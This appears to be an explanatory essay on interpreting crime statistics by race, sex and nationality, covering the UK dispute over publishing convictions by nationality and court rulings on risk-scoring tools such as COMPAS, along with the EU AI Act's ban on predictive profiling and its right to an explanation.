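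When two groups differ, people can be biased in which group they choose to explain. Psychologists asked Americans to explain invented findings about Black and white people, for example that 84% of one group and 44% of the other had confidence in their local police. Half of the participants were told that the more confident group was Black. On average, the explanations mentioned 0.78 attributes of Black people and 0.23 of white people. Across five experiments with 854 adults, participants generally treated white people as the norm and Black people as the exception that needed explaining. In the most recent experiment, Black participants did so too.

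Readers of an arrest table also tend to ask why one group has so many arrests, when it could be just as useful to ask why another has so few. The wealthy suburb of Amherst had few arrests partly because police left most teenage offenders alone. Earlier research found that when explanations of group differences focus on the lower-status group, readers see that group's position as more legitimate and think solutions should aim to change the group.

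These objections apply mainly to statements about causes, and much less to descriptions of what the figure measures. A publisher can always state whether the figure counts arrests or convictions, which years it covers, how many records lack the relevant information and how large each group is. People on both sides can check these facts. A publisher that suggests a cause should also give the evidence for it and the main alternatives, and where the evidence is poor, it should say that the cause is unknown.

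Marvin Wolfgang tried something like this in *Crime and Race* (1964), a year before Geis's article. He accepted that courts convicted Black Americans of street crimes out of proportion to their numbers, but warned that information about offenders' race came only from arrests. He then examined possible causes to challenge the popular belief that Black people had an inborn tendency to commit certain crimes. This took him 71 pages, and a newspaper that reprints one line of a table will leave out the explanation. The most important limits of the data therefore belong in the table itself, preferably in the heading, so that a figure for "arrests for drug offences" is not reprinted as a figure for "drug crime".

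Publishers should also apply the same standard for warnings to every group. If a table of arrests by race carries a warning about police discretion, so should a table of the same arrests by sex or age, because the same discretion affects those figures. Readers who notice that warnings appear only beside politically awkward figures will reasonably suspect that someone is trying to manage their opinions.

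An AI assistant that answers questions about crime rates can do better than a printed table because it can fit the explanation to the question. Someone who asks what share of robbery arrests in 2018 were of Black people needs the number, the source and perhaps a note that victims' descriptions of offenders give a similar share. Someone who asks whether to be afraid of a new neighbour from a higher-rate group most needs to know that very few members of any group commit a robbery in a given year. Adding the same paragraph about biased policing to both answers would not help either person.

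### The British dispute over convictions by nationality

Britain's Ministry of Justice has been resisting a request to publish convictions by nationality. The Centre for Migration Control, a pressure group, asked for the totals under the Freedom of Information Act, with a breakdown by broad type of offence.

The government has given several reasons for not releasing such figures. In a written answer to Parliament, the Ministry of Justice's *Convictions* (2024), a minister said that the central convictions data did not identify an offender's nationality and that searching individual court records would cost too much. The ministry rejected the pressure group's request, saying that the figures were personal information, and later added that answering would exceed the legal cost limit. In May 2026, another minister told Parliament in the ministry's *Convictions* (2026) that the information on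 specific nationalities was "not sufficiently robust" for routine publication.

On 22 June 2026, the Information Commissioner, who enforces the Act, largely ruled against the ministry. According to the ICO's summary of the decision, *Ministry of Justice (MoJ)* (2026), the ministry had not shown that the cost limit applied. The Commissioner accepted the privacy argument only for numbers below five. For example, the ministry could withhold the number if only three people of some nationality had convictions for a certain kind of offence, because readers might work out who they were.

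The Spectator Australia's *What is the MoJ hiding about migrant crime?* (2026) reported in July that the ministry had then begun legal action to overturn the ruling. Adler (2026) writes in *Why is Britain hiding migrant crime figures?* that the appeal was still under way in November, when the ministry again argued that the privacy of the people in the data outweighed the interest in publication. That same week, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, promised to release data on crimes by foreign nationals but gave no date.

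Poor data quality is the reason most relevant to whether the figures would inform anyone. If police failed to record nationality more often for some groups than for others, the table could rank the groups wrongly. The Commissioner's ruling was about cost and privacy and doesn't settle that question. But an official who knows the records are incomplete can publish the share that is missing, so readers can judge how far to trust the rest.

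The wider argument predates this request. The BBC's *Nationalities of foreign criminals to be published* reports that in April 2025 the then Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, ordered officials to publish the nationalities and crimes of foreign offenders by the end of the year, to better inform the public. Rahman (2025), in *Keir Starmer's Weaponisation of Foreign National Crime Statistics Risks Stoking Violence*, warned that ranking crimes by nationality could set off riots like those of the previous summer. The Migrants' Rights Network's *The Hostile Office* objects that publication would deepen prejudice against migrants from certain countries. Adler, a former police intelligence officer who criticises the secrecy, agrees that people could misuse the data "fairly easily". He also points out that Denmark routinely publishes such figures.

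In The Spectator, James Heale argued that the figures would have practical uses, such as deciding which visa applicants need closer checks and negotiating deportation agreements. Using the figures for visa checks would clearly mean applying them to people they don't describe. Suppose most of a country's nationals in Britain arrived as young men looking for casual work, but most of its current visa applicants are nurses. The first group's conviction rate would be very weak evidence about the second, however accurately the ministry had calculated it.

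The form of the figures matters as much as whether they appear. Consider two hypothetical nationalities whose young men have identical conviction rates, as does everyone else:

| | Nationality X | Nationality Y |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 200,000 | 50,000 |
| Young men among them | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Convictions a year | 1,800 | 1,050 |
| Convictions per 1,000 residents | 9 | 21 |
| Convictions per 1,000 young men | 45 | 45 |
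| Convictions per 1,000 other residents | 5 | 5 |

A newspaper that ranked groups by number of convictions would put X first. One that ranked them by convictions per person would put Y first, with more than twice the rate of X. But a young man from X is as likely to have a conviction as a young man from Y, and the group rates differ only because young men make up 40% of Y and 10% of X. If a newspaper published only the totals, its figures would be accurate, but most readers would draw the wrong conclusion.

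Counts of people in custody or awaiting deportation are harder still to interpret. If 100 offenders from each of two countries become due for deportation every year, and one country takes its citizens back after six months while the other takes three years, about 50 people from the first and 300 from the second will be waiting at any time. The newsletter writer thomaster makes a similar point about prisons in England and Wales in *David Lammy's Transparency Paradox*. In March 2026, 10,487 prisoners, about 12% of the total, were foreign nationals, but 441 of them were not being held on criminal charges or sentences. The number of foreign nationals in prison also depends on remand decisions and deportation delays.

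The request to the Ministry of Justice is for numbers of convictions, which correspond to the third row of the table. If the ministry loses its appeal and releases only those, readers will need population figures by nationality, age and sex from elsewhere to compare any two groups. Those figures would also have to cover the same people as the convictions, since a tourist convicted of theft is not counted in the resident population.

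## What the law allows and what reasons a scored person is owed

Judges have had to rule on cases in which a group crime rate, or a score built from one, may have helped put someone in prison. American courts almost never let officials count race against a defendant. They are more lenient about the use of sex, and seldom object to other facts that correlate with race. Canadian and European law focuses more on whether officials have tested a tool and what they know about the person's own conduct.

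### Buck v. Davis and race as a sign of danger

In 1995 Duane Buck killed his former girlfriend and another man in Texas. A Texas jury can impose a death sentence only if it finds the defendant likely to be violent in future. Buck's own lawyer called a psychologist, Walter Quijano, who thought Buck probably would not be violent in prison, because his violence had occurred in romantic relationships and he would have none there. But Quijano also treated race as a statistical risk factor. Johnson, in *Buck v. Davis from the Left*, quotes the entry in his report: "Race. Black: Increased probability." The prosecutor then asked Quijano to confirm that sex and race were both relevant to future danger. The jury sentenced Buck to death.

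The Supreme Court ruled for Buck in 2017, six to two. A lower court had thought that Quijano's two mentions of race could hardly have affected the jury. Howe reports in *Opinion analysis* that Chief Justice John Roberts answered that "some toxins can be deadly in small doses". According to the National Association for Public Defense, the Court added that because "our law punishes people for what they do, not who they are", it would be "patently unconstitutional" for a state to argue that a defendant's race makes him dangerous.

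The ruling did not depend on whether Quijano's statistic was accurate. It was also the wrong statistic, because he relied on the large share of violent offenders who are Black, while the jury needed to know how likely a man with Buck's history was to be violent in prison.

The decision set no test for risk tools, because formally it was about whether Buck's lawyer had been incompetent. Justice Clarence Thomas, dissenting, expected it to have few consequences beyond its unusual facts. Johnson, who defends people facing the death penalty, agrees that it changed little. She regrets this because she regards the injustices in Buck's trial as ordinary in cases that depend on predictions of future danger. The Court also condemned only the part of the prosecutor's question about race. People don't choose their sex or age either, so a strict ban on punishing people for "who they are" would exclude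 both from sentencing.

### State v. Loomis and a secret score that used sex

The main American ruling on risk scores is the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016). Prosecutors believed Eric Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied it, and pleaded guilty only to fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The trial judge ruled out probation, citing the score, the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history, and sentenced him to six years in prison followed by five years of supervision.

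Loomis argued that the score violated his right to due process, meaning fair legal procedure. He said that he couldn't check the score's accuracy because the formula was a trade secret, that he was judged on data about other people, and that his sex was a factor in the score.

The court answered the secrecy objection by saying that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers in his COMPAS report, such as the one recording 12 previous arrests, and could argue that the resulting score was wrong. It accepted that a score based on group data might violate his rights if it decided the sentence by itself, but said that, as one factor among several, the score gave the judge more information for fitting the sentence to the individual. It also noted that both sides accepted that men reoffend more than women on average, and concluded that a tool that ignored this difference would misclassify both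 men and women.

The court therefore allowed judges to use COMPAS, but set limits. They may not use the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be. It can't be the deciding factor in whether an offender can live safely under supervision, and the judge must give independent reasons for the sentence. Any report containing a COMPAS score must also warn the judge that:

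- the company keeps the weights secret
- the scores identify high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals
- some studies suggest that COMPAS may rate too many minority offenders as high risk
- nobody had yet tested the tool on Wisconsin's population
- its developer designed it for prison and probation staff, not for sentencing.

These limits restrict judges less than they appear to. A judge may consider the score when deciding whether supervision would be safe, and the alternative is often prison. The trial judge said he would have given Loomis the same sentence without COMPAS, and the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted this. A defendant has almost no way to disprove such a statement. A judge who reads the warnings also learns to be careful with the score, but not how far to discount a score of 8.

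The court approved the use of sex without knowing how COMPAS used it. Loomis thought COMPAS counted being male as a risk factor. The state thought COMPAS calculated everyone's raw score in the same way and then ranked each person against others of the same sex. That method could give a man a lower final score than a woman with the same raw score. For example, if a raw score is higher than 55% of men's scores and 75% of women's, a man with that score would get a 6 on a ten-point scale and a woman would get an 8. If the state was right, the use of sex may have helped Loomis, and COMPAS may have overstated the risk of women. To support its claim that using sex "promotes accuracy", the court needed evidence about which method COMPAS used and how well it worked.

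### Why American law treats race and sex differently

Loomis did not claim that COMPAS violated the Equal Protection Clause, the part of the US Constitution that limits official discrimination, so the court did not decide that question. Under this clause, judges apply one of three tests, depending on how the government classifies people. A government that classifies people by race must show that the classification is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it nearly always fails. A classification by sex must be substantially related to an important aim. A classification by age needs only a rational connection to a legitimate aim.

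The difference comes mainly from history and from how judges view the traits. The country adopted the clause in 1868, after the abolition of slavery. The Supreme Court has since held that some physical differences between men and women can justify different treatment, but it doesn't accept claims of inherent racial differences as a justification. The ranking doesn't depend on how well each trait predicts crime. American studies mostly find that race adds little to a prediction once a person's record is known, whereas age adds a lot, so the strictest rule reduces the accuracy of risk tools the least.

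The legal case for using sex to predict risk is weaker than *Loomis* suggests. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state had shown that police arrested 2% of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, compared with 0.18% of women. Young men were therefore about 11 times as likely to be arrested, but the law restricted all of them because of the 2%. The Court rejected such "loose-fitting generalities" about groups, even when statistics support them.

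A defendant could argue that a score that counts his sex against him relies on the same kind of generalization. The state would reply that Oklahoma used only sex and age, whereas a risk tool uses sex to refine an estimate based mostly on the person's record. It could add that leaving sex out may lead courts to jail low-risk women. The second argument is stronger because it identifies people who benefit when the tool includes sex.

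### Why the law tolerates proxies

A tool that doesn't use race can still produce very different scores for Black and white defendants. *Washington v. Davis* (1976) concerned a test for police recruits that Black applicants failed far more often than white ones. The Supreme Court held that an unequal result alone does not violate the Equal Protection Clause. A challenger must prove that officials intended to discriminate. A developer may therefore use postcode because it predicts arrest, but not in order to give Black defendants higher scores.

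Judges have a practical reason for this rule. Almost every fact that predicts arrest also correlates with race to some degree, as do the effects of many taxes, licences and benefits. If a correlation were enough, courts would have to examine a large part of what governments do. But the rule works poorly for risk tools, because a fitting procedure has no intentions and a developer who never checks for a racial effect leaves no evidence of wanting one.

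### What the limits mean for correcting a score

The strict test for race also applies when officials want to help a disadvantaged group. The Supreme Court called the test "daunting" in 2023, when it rejected race-conscious university admissions. A court that used a higher cutoff for Black defendants than for white ones would have to pass this test. A developer who used race only to make predictions more accurate would also have to pass it, even in a place such as Kentucky, where using race would have slightly lowered Black defendants' scores for new arrests.

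A general history of discrimination does not satisfy the test. Proof that a particular police force had arrested Black people more often for the same conduct would be a better basis for using race, since the Court has accepted remedies for specific, identified discrimination. The developer would still have to show that no race-neutral method would work, which would be hard because developers can often narrow a racial gap by predicting only violent arrests or by measuring criminal history differently.

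Recording race to audit a tool is much safer, because the tool then scores everyone by the same rule. It is less clear whether a developer may choose between two race-neutral tools because one has a smaller racial gap, since that choice classifies nobody by race but is made for a racial reason. Federal advice has been inconsistent. Pillsbury's *US DOJ Rescinds Disparate Impact Rule*, a law firm's briefing, notes that in July 2025 the Attorney General recommended that federally funded organisations evaluate the racial impact of neutral criteria. Five months later, her department dropped its own rules against such impact.

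### Federal disparate-impact rules since 2025

Those rules came from Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, which bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in any programme that receives federal money, including many police forces and courts. For more than fifty years, the Justice Department's regulations under Title VI also banned disparate impact, meaning methods that had a discriminatory effect even if nobody intended one.

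In April 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to eliminate disparate-impact liability as far as possible. The Department of Justice (2025) removed it from its Title VI regulations in a final rule that took effect on 10 December 2025. The department argued that Title VI prohibits only intentional discrimination, and that fear of liability pushes organisations to balance their results by race, which the Constitution forbids. The U.S. Department of Transportation has made the same change. Gibson Dunn's *DEI Task Force Update* (2026) reports that the Education Department announced its own rule on 23 July 2026. Sixty organisations condemned that rule the same day in a statement published by the National Center for Youth Law, *Civil Rights Groups Condemn Department of Education Final Rule* (2026).

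Even before the new rule, defendants with high scores couldn't sue under the department's disparate-impact regulations, because the Supreme Court ruled in *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001) that private individuals had no right to do so. Only the government could enforce the regulations, by investigating a police force or threatening its funding, and the new rule ends that enforcement. Intentional discrimination remains illegal, and states can still pass stricter laws.

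The department is right that an organisation has to think about race to avoid unequal effects, but it also has to do so to discover that a tool is biased. The change gives police forces one less reason to check for that bias.

### How California lets defendants use group statistics

Group statistics can also be evidence for a defendant. In *McCleskey v. Kemp* (1987), a Black man sentenced to death in Georgia for killing a white police officer relied on a study of more than 2,000 murder cases. After adjustment for other facts about the case, the odds of a death sentence were 4.3 times as high for defendants whose victims were white as for those whose victims were Black. The Supreme Court assumed that the study was sound but upheld the sentence, because the figures did not prove that anyone had discriminated against McCleskey himself.

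California's Racial Justice Act, passed in 2020, rejects that reasoning for the state's courts. A defendant doesn't have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate. He may only need to show that he faced a more serious charge or got a longer sentence than similar defendants of other races, and that this happens more often to people of his race in the same county.

Suppose prosecutors in a county could seek a longer sentence against 200 Latino and 200 white defendants with similar conduct and records, and did so against 80 of the Latino defendants (40%) and 40 of the white defendants (20%). A Latino defendant who faced the longer sentence could rely on this difference, and the prosecution could try to explain it by something other than race. If he won, the court could order a new trial or a new sentence, or reduce the charge.

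This is compatible with refusing to let prosecutors use group rates, because the two kinds of statistic describe different people. A crime rate describes what other members of the defendant's group did, while the charging rate describes the conduct of the prosecutor's office, which the defendant is challenging. The charging rate still doesn't prove that bias affected his own case, since prosecutors would have sought longer sentences against some of the 80 even without bias. California has decided that the state should bear that uncertainty.

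Applying the Act raises the reference class problem, because someone has to decide which defendants are similar. Criminal records are the hardest part of this comparison. Prosecutors may treat people with equally long records alike even though biased police stops lengthened some of those records. The Act therefore requires judges to consider evidence that racial profiling or biased policing affected a defendant's conviction history.

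### Ewert v. Canada and untested tools

Canadian law has made institutions responsible for checking the tools they use for bias. In the Supreme Court of Canada's *Ewert v. Canada* (2018), Jeffrey Ewert, a Métis man who had spent over 30 years in federal prisons, challenged five tools that the prison service used to assess psychopathy and the risk of reoffending. The tools' developers had tested them mainly on non-Indigenous people. The results affected his security level, his chances of parole and his escorted leave from prison.

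Canadian law requires the prison service to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure that information about prisoners is as accurate as possible. Seven of the nine judges held that test results count as information and that the service had broken this duty. It had known for years that the tools might be culturally biased, but it had done no research on these five, even though such research was feasible. The two dissenting judges thought the law required the service only to record the results correctly.

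Ewert's claim under this law was much easier to win than his constitutional claims because he did not have to prove that the tools were inaccurate. His equality claim failed because no evidence showed that the tools overestimated the risk of Indigenous prisoners. His liberty claim failed because he had not shown that using the tools on them had no rational connection to the aim of predicting risk accurately. His own expert had said that the bias might be tolerable or profound. The prison service held the data that could have settled this, so when the prisoner must prove bias, the institution benefits from not checking for it.

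The majority also noted that an untested tool might underestimate risk and endanger the public. It relied on a section of the law that requires the prison service to respond to the needs of Indigenous people and other groups, and wrote that officials must abandon the assumption that treating everyone the same is always fair. American equal protection law comes close to that assumption where race is concerned.

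Ewert won a declaration that the service had broken the law, but the court did not overturn any decision about him. To keep using the tools, the service would have to study whether they work differently for Indigenous prisoners, and might then have to change or abandon them. The court did not specify how large a difference would be too large.

### What the EU has banned

Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(d) of the European Union's AI Act has forbidden anyone to sell or use an AI system that predicts whether a person will commit a crime "based solely on" profiling or on an assessment of personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means the automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone. The Act's examples of characteristics include nationality, place of birth, number of children, debt and type of car.

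The ban's scope depends on the word "solely". The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) explain that a system can fall outside the ban if it also considers other factors that are "real, substantial and meaningful". A police force couldn't make a nationality-based system legal by adding a trivial extra input. The clearest examples of factors that would count are verifiable facts linking the person to a crime. The ban also does not apply where AI supports a human assessment of someone's involvement in crime that already rests on such facts. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

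The Commission's examples show where it draws the line:

| System | Likely status |
|---|---|
| Predicts terrorism from age, nationality, address, type of car and marital status | Banned |
| Rates a child's risk of offending from the risk levels of siblings, friends and parents | Banned |
| Helps a judge decide on detention before trial, using data on criminal history, age group, income and employment | Allowed, with safeguards |
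| Estimates the risk of burglary in each district of a city | Outside the ban |
| Predicts a resident's offending from a profile that includes the district's crime rate, with no facts about conduct | Banned |

In the first two examples, someone with no known link to a crime is judged by what other people did. The Commission states that applying a group profile to an individual counts as profiling. On this point, the Act is consistent with the objection to using even accurate group rates against a person.

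The third example shows how little the ban protects defendants. Once someone faces a serious charge, a judge may use a tool that draws on age and income, even though the charge concerns a past offence and the tool predicts a future one. COMPAS would probably be legal in Europe if a judge made the final decision. Its supplier and users would have to follow the Act's rules for high-risk systems, including oversight by trained people who can overrule the system.

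Forecasts about places mostly fall outside the ban because they don't assess a particular person. They become assessments of a person when a system adds the district's risk to someone's profile, as in the last example. But the ban doesn't cover an officer who follows a crime map to a street and stops a resident, because the AI system has made no prediction about that resident. The ban also doesn't cover predictions about companies or minor administrative offences, and the Act doesn't apply at all to systems used only for national security.

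Other European laws fill some of the gaps. Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* notes that a rule for police data forbids profiling that discriminates on the basis of especially sensitive data, which include ethnic origin but not age, sex or nationality. A tool that the ban permits can still be unlawful or work badly. The Forum describes OxRec, a Dutch tool for predicting reoffending that the probation service used about 44,000 times a year. The Commission's guidelines had cited OxRec when describing the opportunities that such systems offer police, but an investigation found that it misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, relied on outdated data and broke privacy law. The justice ministry told the service to fix it or stop using it.

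### Why people need an explanation

Loomis could see his answers and his score but not the rule that connected them. The philosopher Kate Vredenburgh argues in *The Right to Explanation* (2022) that people are entitled to more than this when an institution has power over them and they can't easily leave it. She says they have an interest in "informed self-advocacy", the ability to represent their interests and values to those who make decisions about them.

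People who know the rules before a decision can take them into account when planning. Afterwards, they can spot a mistake, challenge the decision, or campaign for a better rule. Vredenburgh concludes that institutions owe people an explanation of how the rules led to the decision and of why the institution thinks those rules are justified. With both explanations, Loomis would have learned how many points his 12 arrests added and why a court should count arrests that did not lead to a conviction.

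Courts can choose tools without secrets, so companies' objection that disclosure would destroy trade secrets is a weak reason to withhold information from a defendant. The Public Safety Assessment's factors and points are public, and since 2019 Idaho has required developers of pretrial tools to open their records to inspection. Jorgensen also considered the worry that people will manipulate a rule once they know it. There is little reason for that worry when the rule counts past convictions, because nobody can erase those.

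Explanations are also of little use to people who can't act on them. When Ewert complained in the 2000s, the prison service admitted that it knew of no research validating the tools for Indigenous prisoners. But the courts did not reach a final judgment that the service had broken the law until 2018.

### The AI Act's right to an explanation

Article 86 of the AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision based on a high-risk system has legal or similarly serious effects on them and they think it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. They can ask whoever used the system for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. EU or national law can make exceptions.

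Under the timetable adopted in 2024, the Article 86 right to an explanation began to apply on 2 August 2026. EU legislators have since moved to delay the main rules on high-risk systems until December 2027. The delay covers the rules that classify systems as high-risk, but not Article 86 itself. A police force could therefore argue that nobody can claim an explanation until the classification rules take effect.

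The right under Article 86 covers the first of Vredenburgh's explanations better than the second, because a court could describe the main elements of its decision without defending the rule behind them. The Act's list of high-risk systems also leaves out crime maps, so someone police stop because of a map has no right under the article to learn why the officers were there.

### Why a list of factors is not enough

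An institution might try to satisfy a duty to explain by listing the factors behind a score. Suppose a tool gives a defendant 4 points for being under 23, 3 for a previous arrest and 2 for unstable housing, and a court detains anyone with 7 or more. A 22-year-old with a previous arrest and unstable housing gets 9. The court tells him that it relied on "age, criminal history and housing".

The list is accurate but would mislead him. He might spend a week finding a flat, which would lower his score to 7 and leave him in jail. The court would detain any 22-year-old with a previous arrest, whatever his housing. If he knew the points and the cutoff, he could see that his best hope was to show that the arrest record belonged to someone else, which would lower his score to 6.

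To understand a score of 9, he needs to know what the tool predicts and how often people with that score had the outcome, as well as the points. If 35 out of 100 did, and the outcome was any new arrest, his lawyer can argue that most people with his score were not arrested again and that many of the arrests were probably for minor offences. The lawyer can also ask whether anyone has tested the tool on people from the client's group, the question Ewert spent 18 years trying to get answered.

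The court must still justify the rule. The higher arrest rate among people under 23 explains why age improves the prediction, but not why this defendant should be detained because of it. A judge might answer that the risk of serious violence is high enough to justify detaining anyone who poses it, and that no less restrictive measure would work. The defendant could dispute both claims with evidence about himself, such as a job offer or a relative willing to supervise him.
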